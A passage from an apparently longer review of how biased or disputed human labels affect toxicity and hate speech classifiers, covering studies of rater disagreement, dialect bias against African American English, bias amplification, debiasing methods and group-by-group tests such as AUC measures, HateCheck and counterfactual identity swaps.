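A developer who checks raters against the majority might even dismiss D and E as careless, since they match it on only two posts. The same problem can affect statistical corrections. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, assume that each comment has one true label and try to recover it by estimating the biases of individual raters and demographic groups. They lack true labels, so their first analysis uses the majority vote instead. D marks as toxic one of the three posts that the majority calls toxic and two of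 the three it calls harmless, so a "toxic" label from D would count as evidence that a post is harmless. Their full method repeatedly revises its estimates of the true labels, but it starts from the raters' average, which favors the majority.

Keeping the share of "toxic" votes instead of a yes or no would preserve some information. The friendly posts would get 60% and the coded insults 40%. But five people guessing at random could produce the same shares. Only a record of who gave each label would show that D and E hold a consistent view.

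### Why demographics alone are a poor guide

Liu and colleagues found differences when they compared groups of raters who had labelled the same Wikipedia comments. Native speakers of English marked 16.9% of the comments as toxic, compared with 11.8% for non-native speakers. Women marked 16.4% as toxic and men 12.1%.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, tested such traits more strictly in four datasets with more than 200,000 labels. Their statistical model gives each rater and each post its own baseline. Without these baselines, 50 labels from one unusually strict woman can be counted as 50 independent pieces of evidence about women. In the two datasets they analysed whole, no trait had a clear effect by itself. Combinations of traits sometimes did. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher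 ratings than younger liberals.

Only two rater characteristics had a clear effect in each of three subsets of another dataset: whether the rater was fine with seeing the particular comment, and whether they wanted it removed. These attitudes had more consistent effects than demographics, but they measure almost the same thing as the toxicity rating. Someone who wants a comment removed probably considers it toxic, but that doesn't explain why. The absence of demographic effects is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the method deliberately pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero and one dataset had only 262 raters.

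Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reached a more positive conclusion about demographics. They looked for comments whose ratings split into opposing camps, and found that gender and race helped explain the splits in four datasets. Their findings are compatible with those of Maurer and colleagues, because differences on individual comments can cancel out in an average. For example, each of the five raters in the table above marks three posts as toxic, so comparing their overall rates would show no difference.

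Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found, however, that with only about five raters per comment, some splits could not be explained by any grouping of the raters. They estimate that reliable results need up to 20 raters per comment. Researchers also need records of who the raters were. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists several datasets with such records, including an Indonesian one that records raters' religion, disability and presidential vote.

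### Disagreement as error or as information

As *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) explains, dataset builders have traditionally treated disagreement as noise for a vote to remove. If raters make independent mistakes, this works well. Suppose each of five raters is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

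Voting thus reduces the error rate from 20% to about 6%. If the raters all make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20%.

Some disagreement is noise, since people don't always agree with themselves. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), a person who relabelled 232 weather images after three months changed 54% of the labels, usually to a neighbouring category. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more with the majority vote of three human coders than with the individual coders, which suggests that voting removed some individual quirks.

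Other researchers regard disagreement among annotators as information worth keeping. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, which suggests that it wasn't just random error, since random errors should matter less as ratings accumulate.

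Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found similar evidence in HateXplain, a collection of posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. They also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Where they were divided between "hate speech" and "offensive", 73% of the pairs of workers who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words. They had apparently noticed the same things but applied different thresholds for hate speech. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, however, that with three raters per post, a two-to-one split can still result from one person's misreading.

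They then tested whether a classifier could use the disagreement. A classifier trained on majority labels was right about 80% of the time on unanimous posts and 58% on disputed ones. Training on the shares of votes did not help, and learning each worker's labels separately reduced accuracy on disputed posts to 55%, although the classifier was less confident when it was wrong. These results are a poor test of whether minority views are worth keeping, because the majority label always counted as correct and a classifier that had learned the minority's view would have been scored as wrong. The version that learned individual workers' labels also averaged its predictions at the end, which is close to taking a vote.

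In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to use labels alone to find out why raters disagree. They used 350 conversations between people and chatbots, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. A language model first marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject. The researchers then fitted readable rules to each rater's labels, of the form "unsafe if A and B occur, or if C and D occur", and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. In an earlier check with two simulated raters, one told to accept weapons and the other drugs, the method identified the difference.

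Some raters marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions should reduce this error. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the safety policy had left open. Millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe when a user claimed the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject. For most demographic groups, the rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

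A rule may predict someone's labels without being the reason they chose them, and with only 350 conversations, several rules may fit the labels equally well. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that demographic identity causes the differences. They also note that clarifying an unclear policy often means choosing between the raters' values.

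## Training experiments on biased labels

The rater surveys don't show how much of the raters' bias a classifier picks up. Researchers study this by training classifiers on labels with known or suspected errors and examining the classifiers' mistakes. The results depend heavily on whether the label errors follow a pattern.

### Scattered and patterned errors

Suppose the members of a group write 1,000 harmless posts, and raters wrongly mark 200 of them (20%) as toxic.

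If the raters make mistakes at random, about 20% each of the greetings, recipes and jokes get a toxic label. Training pushes the score for each kind of post towards its share of toxic labels, so the scores rise from about 0 to about 0.2. "Harmless" is still the more likely label for every kind of post, so a classifier that picks the more likely label gets all 1,000 posts right, although 200 of its training labels were wrong.

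Now suppose 200 of the posts contain a certain word and the raters make all their errors on those posts. Every example with the word has a toxic label, so the classifier learns to score such posts near 1 and flags them all. The raters' error rate is 20% in both cases, but the classifier's is 0% in the first and 20% in the second.

A classifier can learn to flag a word even if raters mislabel only some of the posts that contain it. If 300 harmless posts contain the word and raters label 200 of them toxic, then 67% of the posts with the word carry a toxic label. A classifier that relies on the word will flag all 300, including the 100 that the raters labeled correctly.

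Scattered errors can still do damage. A site that removes everything scoring above 0.15 would remove all 1,000 posts in the first example, and a very flexible network can memorise individual wrong labels. Borderline posts are also at risk. Let p be the truly toxic share among posts that look alike to the classifier. If raters wrongly mark 20% of the harmless ones, the share with a toxic label is

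p + 0.2(1 − p),

which passes 50% once p exceeds 37.5%. If the classifier can recognise the group, it will flag that group's posts at 37.5% and everyone else's at 50%.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

The best-known evidence that labelling errors follow a pattern concerns African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets. Crowd workers had labelled the 24,783 tweets in the Davidson collection as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the about 100,000 tweets in the Founta collection as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

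The tweets had no dialect labels, so the researchers estimated dialect with an existing statistical model, built from 60 million tweets and census data for the places they came from. The model uses the words in a tweet to estimate the probability that it is in AAE. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta collection.

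These correlations could come from the choice of tweets as well as from the raters. The Davidson collection came from a search for terms on a hate speech list, and 77% of its tweets were labelled offensive. Such a search finds AAE tweets that contain reclaimed slurs but misses ordinary AAE tweets.

Sap and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each collection and tested it on tweets left out of training. The table shows how often the classifiers gave a label to tweets that the raters had labeled differently.

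| Training data | Wrongly predicted label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta | None of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

"White-aligned" tweets use words typical of areas with mostly white residents. The classifiers more often made the opposite mistake on these tweets, failing to flag ones the raters had objected to. The Davidson classifier was still more accurate overall on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on White-aligned ones (87.5%), presumably because raters had called most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier did the same.

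As in the study of Gab posts, the raters' labels served as the correct answers, so mistakes the classifier shared with the raters did not count as errors. The 46.3% consists of errors the classifier added to those of the raters, as in the example of the 100 correctly labelled posts.

Sap and colleagues ran both classifiers on two more collections of tweets to test whether the pattern held. The first collection had 56 million tweets with estimated dialects. The Davidson classifier gave the AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for the White-aligned tweets. The second collection had tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey, and the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. The Founta classifier produced similar ratios for "abusive".

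Neither of these collections had toxicity labels, so a difference in scores could reflect a real difference in toxicity. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They say in a footnote that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms for swearing and abuse. The assumption is reasonable as a starting point, but the size of the measured bias depends on it.

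Inferring dialect from words can also make the result circular. If the statistical model treats a swearword as a sign of AAE and the toxicity classifier treats it as a sign of abuse, the two will agree even if nothing else about AAE affects the classifier. The survey collection avoids this problem because writers reported their own race, and the gap there was smaller, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2.1. The difference doesn't show how much of the larger gap was circular, because many African Americans don't write in AAE, or not all the time. The estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of only 0.21 with writers' stated race.

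### Telling raters about the dialect

The same paper reports an experiment on the raters. It used 1,351 tweets from both collections, and five people rated each tweet in each of three conditions. One set of workers saw only the tweet. A second set also saw its estimated dialect and was told to think of dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third set was told to consider the author's likely race. All the workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone.

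On a scale where "no" counts as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the mean answer to the second question for AAE tweets fell from 0.55 without the extra information to 0.44 with either kind. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with the dialect information and to 30.1% with the race information. Workers' ratings of how offensive the tweets were to themselves fell significantly only when the instructions mentioned race, from 0.33 to 0.25.

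Because the tweets were the same in all conditions, it was the extra information that changed the judgements. At least some labels in such collections therefore depend on what the raters know about the speaker. The experiment doesn't prove that the lower ratings were right. Sap and colleagues raise the possibility that some workers softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced; 75% of the workers described themselves as white. The experiment also didn't include training a classifier on the new labels to see whether its bias shrank.

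### Five collections compared

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, repeated the classifier test with five collections, including one that Davidson had helped make. They used simple classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases, without word vectors from other text, so any bias had to come from the collections. They compared the predictions for 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote AAE with those for 14.5 million tweets by people who mostly wrote White-aligned English. The table gives the main results, with the collections again named after their makers.

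| Training data | Predicted label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

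Only one of the study's eleven comparisons showed a significantly higher rate for White-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data labeled 0.3% of them racist, compared with 0.1% of AAE tweets. Most of the racist examples in that data were anti-Muslim, so the classifier had few examples of other kinds of racism to learn from.

The ratio for sexism was 2.0 with the Waseem labels, even though they came from feminist and anti-racist activists, who might be expected to be more careful. Davidson and colleagues suspect that activists may share the biases of other raters. But the choice of tweets could also be responsible, because the activists labelled tweets from the same keyword search as the Waseem and Hovy collection.

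A second experiment tested how much of the gap came from a few words. The n-word with an "-a" ending, which African Americans mostly use innocuously, was fifteen times as common in the AAE tweets as in the White-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained it, most gaps narrowed and some reversed. The Davidson classifier labeled 57.8% of these AAE tweets as hate speech and 41.8% as offensive, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of the White-aligned ones.

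Davidson and colleagues conclude that the bias tends to persist among tweets with the same keyword. But this classifier gave one of the two labels to about 99% of the tweets in both groups, which suggests that dialect affected which label a tweet received but hardly affected whether it received one. Much of the original gap could therefore come from how often each group uses the keyword. This makes no difference to an AAE speaker whose friendly tweet is flagged, but it matters to a developer because the labels on tweets containing a few specific words are easier to check than the labels on a whole dialect.

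### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers rarely know which labels in a real dataset are wrong. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by adding errors deliberately. They took seven datasets on subjects such as income, reoffending and medical images, and changed a set share of one disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They then trained classifiers on the altered data and tested them on unaltered data.

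Their main measure is the gap in true positive rates, where the true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that a classifier finds. A gap of 20 percentage points might mean that the classifier finds 70% of the high earners among men and 50% among women. The table gives four examples. The classifiers were not given group membership, so the last column shows how well the remaining features predict it, as an AUC.

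| Task and disadvantaged group | Gap, no flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | AUC for group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, women | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Employment, people who are not white | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Not reoffending, African Americans | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |

Within the group, the flips did not depend on any word or feature, yet they had a large effect in the first two rows, for the same reason as with the borderline posts. If a share p of similar women have high incomes and 20% of their positive labels are flipped, the recorded share is 0.8p, which exceeds 50% only when p exceeds 62.5%. If 80% are flipped, the recorded share can never exceed 50%. Errors that are random within a group still form a pattern across the whole dataset, which a classifier can learn if it can recognise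 the group.

When a classifier can't recognize the group from its features, the flipped labels look like noise spread over everyone. On the employment data, the true positive rate fell for both groups, which kept the gap small. The disadvantaged group also made up only 11% of that dataset, so even flipping all its positive labels changed few labels overall. The income data provide better evidence that recognition matters. As Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely tied to the group one by one, the flips had less and less effect.

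Another experiment compared leaving a group out of the training data with including it with bad labels. With correct labels, the gap was 8 points when women were included in the income data and 21 when they were left out. Including women but flipping 20% of their positive labels also gave a gap of 21, so the flips widened the gap as much as having no data on women.

In six of eight comparisons with 20% of the labels flipped, the gap was smaller when the group was missing. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that omission "may" then be preferable, but the support for this is weak, because only one of the six differences was larger than its standard deviation over ten training runs. That difference was for unmarried people in the income data, where omission reduced the gap from 43 points to about 29. Omission also reduced the gap with the original labels, from 36 points to 29, so the flips account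 for only about half of the benefit.

The experiment treats the original labels as correct, although some are flawed proxies. The label flips also follow a more regular pattern than real prejudice does. Within those limits, the experiment shows that wrong labels alone can cause a large disparity, because nothing else in the data changed.

### Bias amplification

A classifier can be more skewed than its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration, using a model trained to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40% to 12%. Over 212 activities, the skew grew by an average of 5 percentage points, although it grew in fewer than half of them.

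Researchers call this bias amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which deals with the automated scoring of English learners, defines it as a simple difference:

amplification = gap between groups in the predictions − gap between groups in the labels.

A model can amplify a skew in its training labels just by choosing the likelier label. Suppose the model can identify the cook's gender in only half of the photographs, and 33% of the cooks in each half are men. In the clear photographs, it correctly labels 33% of the cooks as men. In the unclear ones, "woman" is always the likelier label, so it labels none of them as men. The overall share labeled as men is 16.5%, close to what Zhao and colleagues found, although their model may have worked differently. The model's scores could be accurate throughout, at 33% for "man" in every unclear photograph, and the added skew would appear only when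 the scores were converted into labels. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves the stronger result that when classes are hard to tell apart, even the best possible classifier may give nearly everything the same label, although the labels in the data are almost evenly divided.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, investigated when classifiers amplify bias in their training data. They divided images into two classes and created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, like photographic negatives. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other, so inversion was a useful but imperfect clue to the class. The networks amplified this skew, most strongly early in training, when they relied on inversion because it was easy to detect. When the researchers swapped the two roles, making the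 group harder to recognise than the class, the networks at first reduced the skew.

Hall and colleagues found more amplification in very small and very large networks than in medium-sized ones. They suggest that a small network can detect only the easy clue, while a large one can use both clues and becomes overconfident. Toxicity detection seems to meet the main condition for amplification, since a slur is easier to recognise than an insult that depends on the whole sentence. But this extrapolates from two-class image tasks with artificial groups.

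The strongest evidence against amplification as a general rule comes from image generators. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with its training images. Over 62 occupations, the skew towards one gender seemed to grow by 12.6 percentage points. For example, women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones.

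The comparison was misleading, because people often mention gender in a caption when the gender is unexpected. Captions gave the gender for 68% of the female mechanics in the training data but only 30% of the male ones. The prompts for new pictures, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", did not mention gender. Among training pictures of engineers with captions that also left it out, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures. When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions that resembled the prompts and did not mention gender, the average amplification fell to 4.4 points.

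Their result means that a model can seem to amplify a bias only because the test material differs from the training material. This applies to the AAE studies too, because tweets found with a list of slurs differ from tweets in general. The result doesn't refute the experiments of Hall and colleagues, who drew their training and test images from the same source.

Whether an experiment finds amplification also depends on the measure used. In *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), Wang and Russakovsky criticise the 2017 measure for mixing different kinds of amplification and ignoring how common each group is. In simulations for *DPA* (2024), one later measure showed amplification for every combination of data and model, while another was always zero if the dataset was balanced. As of June 2026, *Position* (2026) still listed as an open problem the lack of studies that connect skewed data to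 biased models through every stage of training.

All these measures use the training labels as the baseline, so a classifier that copies its raters' prejudice exactly has an amplification of zero, and one that partly corrects it has a negative score. Zhao and colleagues' method, which adjusts predictions to match the proportions in the training data, raised the share of cooks predicted to be male from 16% to 20%. Even if such a method worked perfectly, the predictions would still be as biased as the labels.

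### Correcting the labels or the training

A developer who suspects biased labels can change the labels or try to make training less sensitive to their bias. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared the two approaches on the Founta collection, with "hateful" and "abusive" merged into "toxic".

One automatic method trains two models together. The first receives only the suspect feature, such as the estimated dialect, and learns whatever that feature can predict. The second learns the rest, and the developer keeps only that model. Other methods filter the training data, for example by removing tweets that are easy for simple classifiers to label, on the theory that easy examples often contain misleading clues.

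To correct the labels, Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in White-aligned English. If raters had called a tweet toxic but a classifier found the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the label to harmless. They changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

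The table shows the false positive rate on AAE tweets and the share of tweets flagged in the collection from users who had stated their race.

| Training | False positives, AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 points |
| Two models, dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 points |
| Easy examples removed | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 points |
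| Only hard examples kept | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 points |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 points |

Correcting the labels gave the best result on both tests but slightly reduced measured performance. One filtering method did nearly as well on false positives but barely changed the difference between authors. Automatic methods also had side effects when the researchers applied them to swearwords. Training two models reduced false positives on tweets with swearwords from 65% to 44%, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 94% to 90% and raised false positives on tweets with harmless identity terms from 10% to 14%.

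The comparison favours relabelling because every correction changed an AAE tweet from toxic to harmless. A classifier trained on the new labels would therefore flag fewer AAE tweets even if many of the changes were wrong. The check of 50 tweets is the main evidence that most were right. GPT-3 may also have removed real insults while rewriting the tweets, and it had probably seen little AAE. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice and recommend hiring AAE speakers or experts as raters.

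Another approach, invariant risk minimization, looks for clues that work equally well in several sources of data. Suppose that 80% of the comments mentioning a certain group are toxic on one site and 90% on another. Ordinary training pools the sites and settles on a score of about 0.85, which is too high for the first site and too low for the second. Invariant risk minimization adds a penalty for such mismatches. In its practical form, it minimises

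Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the classifier's score before its conversion to a probability, Rₑ is its average loss on source e, and w is a multiplier that would make all the scores more or less extreme. If changing w slightly would improve the fit to one source, the slope of the loss on that source is not zero, which adds a penalty with weight λ. For a predicted probability of 0.85, the slope is about +0.087 on the first site and −0.087 on the second. These slopes cancel when the data are pooled, but the penalty uses their squares, which add up. A clue that was right 75% of the time on both sites would add no penalty, so a large λ leads the classifier to use it over the stronger but less stable one.

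Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) tried this on news-site comments in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, using the 80% and 90% from the example. They reversed the correlation in the test data, so that only 10% of the comments about the group were toxic. On comments about Black people, the classifier was right 48% of the time with ordinary training and 58% with invariant training. A measure of the gaps in error rates fell from 50% to 30%.

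The improvement apparently came from the length of the comments. When Adragna and colleagues represented each comment by the average of its word vectors, which hides its length, invariant training did no better than guessing. Length predicted toxicity consistently on both training sites, but it has nothing to do with why a comment is toxic. The researchers also chose their settings partly from results on the test data, so the reported gains are larger than a developer could expect.

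Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) later tested invariant training more widely in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. In each of three text collections, they created misleading clues in three ways, including biased selection of texts. When the clue reversed in the test data, invariant training was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. When the clue stayed the same, invariant training was 2 to 12 points less accurate. It also did better on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies in which gender and profession are naturally linked, after the researchers varied the strength of that link between the training sources.

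Grunenwald and colleagues also added random label noise. The more they added, the more classifiers trained in the ordinary way relied on the misleading clue, because the noise weakened the genuine clues. Random label errors can therefore make a classifier more dependent on a systematic one. Classifiers trained with the invariant method were largely unaffected.

However, none of these clues came from prejudiced raters, and the method works only when a correlation differs between sources. If raters on every site mislabel friendly AAE greetings equally often, the link between dialect and toxicity is stable, so the method would not reject it. Changing the labels would still work, but only if the new raters understand the greetings.

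## Testing finished classifiers group by group

People can test a classifier for bias without access to its training data or raters. They need a set of labelled texts and a record of which groups each text mentions, so that they can compare the classifier's scores for texts about one group with its scores for the rest. Most such tests treat the labels as correct, so they miss any errors the classifier shares with the people who labelled the texts.

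### Three AUCs and the average equality gap

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed five measures that do not depend on a threshold. The measures compare comments that mention a group with all other comments, called the background. The people a comment mentions may not be the people who wrote it.

Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these scores.

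| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Mentions the group | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.95 |

The subgroup AUC is the ordinary AUC computed only on comments about the group. It is low when the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments poorly within the group. Here both toxic comments score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1.0. The AUC within the background is also 1.0, so the classifier looks perfect on both measures.

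The BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless comments about the group. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. In the fourth pair, the harmless comment scores 0.7 and the toxic one 0.6. A low BPSN AUC suggests that the classifier may produce false positives for the group.

The BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments about the group. A low value suggests that the classifier will miss abuse of the group. The value is 1.0 in the example.

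A threshold of 0.5 classifies every background comment correctly but flags a harmless comment about the group. Raising it to 0.75 corrects that mistake but misses the toxic background comment that scored 0.6. Each row has a threshold that works, but no single threshold works for all eight comments.

The average equality gap (AEG) compares comments that have the same label. For toxic comments it is

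positive AEG = 1/2 − P(a toxic background comment outscores a toxic comment about the group),

with both comments drawn at random. In the example this never happens, so the positive AEG is 0.5, its maximum. The negative AEG does the same for harmless comments. The background comment scores higher in one pair out of four, which gives 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Values above zero mean that comments about the group tend to score higher, and values below zero that they tend to score lower. (Borkan and colleagues also define the gap as an area between two curves, which gives the opposite sign, but their results follow the version here.)

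The AEG can detect a shift too small to make harmless comments score higher than toxic ones. In one simulation by Borkan and colleagues, all three AUCs were at least 0.99 while both gaps were 0.42. Such a shift is harmless if the site chooses its threshold well, but not if the threshold falls between the two groups' scores. In another simulation, the group's scores had the same average as the background's but were more spread out, and none of the five measures detected a problem.

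### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with a later one, whose developers had added harmless text to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues recommended. The table shows results for some of the 50 identity terms, tested in sentences like those in the earlier template test.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first | BPSN AUC, later | Negative AEG, first | Negative AEG, later |
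|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The first model scored a toxic sentence without the word "homosexual" above a harmless sentence with it only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The later model did so 91% of the time. The first model's subgroup AUC for the word was already 0.98, so a test using only sentences that contain the word would have missed the problem.

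The negative AEG hardly moved for "gay". Even with the later model, harmless sentences containing the word outscored other harmless sentences 97% of the time. The correction could still have lowered their scores, because the AEG depends only on the order of the scores. It would stay the same if the harmless sentences with "gay" fell from 0.9 to 0.2 while the others remained at 0.05. The two measures together suggest that the scores fell far enough to separate most harmless sentences with "gay" from toxic ones, but not far enough to match those of other harmless sentences. The gap grew for "queer" and "black".

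Templates are much simpler than real comments, so Borkan and colleagues also collected 1.8 million comments from online forums. Crowd workers labelled every comment for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, also marked which identities each one mentioned. The workers could recognise phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity terms would miss. Of the comments about homosexuality, 28% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Such differences do not distort the AUCs, because these are calculated from pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment.

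The real comments revealed more bias than the templates, mostly towards false positives. On comments under 100 characters, the later model did better for most groups. It did not improve for Black or Asian people, and the developers had added no harmless text about either. Over comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little. The added text was mostly short, so the correction may not have carried over to longer comments, though the bias in those had also been weaker before the correction.

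### HateCheck

Group averages don't show which kinds of sentence cause the errors. A functional test, an idea from software engineering, uses examples written to check one ability. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created *HateCheck*, a set of 29 such tests for hate speech classifiers, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

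Five trained annotators checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and every other sentence made from the same template, which left 3,728.

They then tested four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, a Google language model, that they had trained further on the Davidson and Founta collections. The others were Perspective and a commercial filter called SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

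| Test | Correct label | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | hateful | 87 | 76 | 100 | 5 |
| Slurs used as insults | hateful | 60 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
| Reclaimed slurs | harmless | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| "No [group] deserves to die" and similar | harmless | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | harmless | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
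| Neutral mentions of a group | harmless | 21 | 59 | 84 | 100 |
| Praise for a group | harmless | 22 | 53 | 54 | 100 |

SiftNinja scored high on harmless sentences because it called almost everything harmless, and it caught only 9% of the hateful sentences. Perspective caught 90% of the hateful sentences but recognized fewer than half of the harmless ones as harmless. It seems to have learned that phrases like "deserves to die" are hateful without learning how "no" changes their meaning.

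HateCheck also has 421 templates, each with seven versions about different groups. The BERT model trained on Davidson data correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. The one trained on Founta data did worst on sentences about disabled people, with 37% correct. Because the models shared an architecture, Röttger and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the training data matter. But a functional test cannot show whether the errors come from the choice of texts or from the labels.

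Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one weakness. The original suite also covers only English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends it to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. It therefore lacks one of the tests that all four classifiers failed.

### Swapping one identity term for another

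Another method is to compare a classifier's scores on a matched pair, two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) found in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that a toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. The tester doesn't need to know the true label, only that both sentences should have the same one.

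For a comment x with score f(x), the counterfactual gap is

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swapped versions x′.

The same classifier scored "Some people are Jewish" at 0.28, and the versions with "Muslim" and "Christian" at 0.46 and 0.04. The gap for "Some people are gay" is the average difference between its score and the scores of the versions with "straight", "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Christian", which is (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.78. Over short, harmless comments from an internet forum, the average gap for 35 identity terms was 0.14.

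A small gap does not guarantee correct scores. Garg and colleagues trained one classifier with every listed identity term replaced by the same placeholder. Its gap was zero, but it gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.61. They trained another with a penalty

λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where g is the score before its conversion to a probability and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 5, the average gap fell to 0.002 and both sentences scored 0.14. The overall AUC stayed at about 0.96, but the classifier missed more of the toxic comments that contained identity terms.

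The penalised classifier missed some toxic comments that the original classifier caught, because swapping a term can change what a sentence means. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier ought to score them differently. Of 83 comments missed in this way, an author judged that 27 had a swap of this kind.

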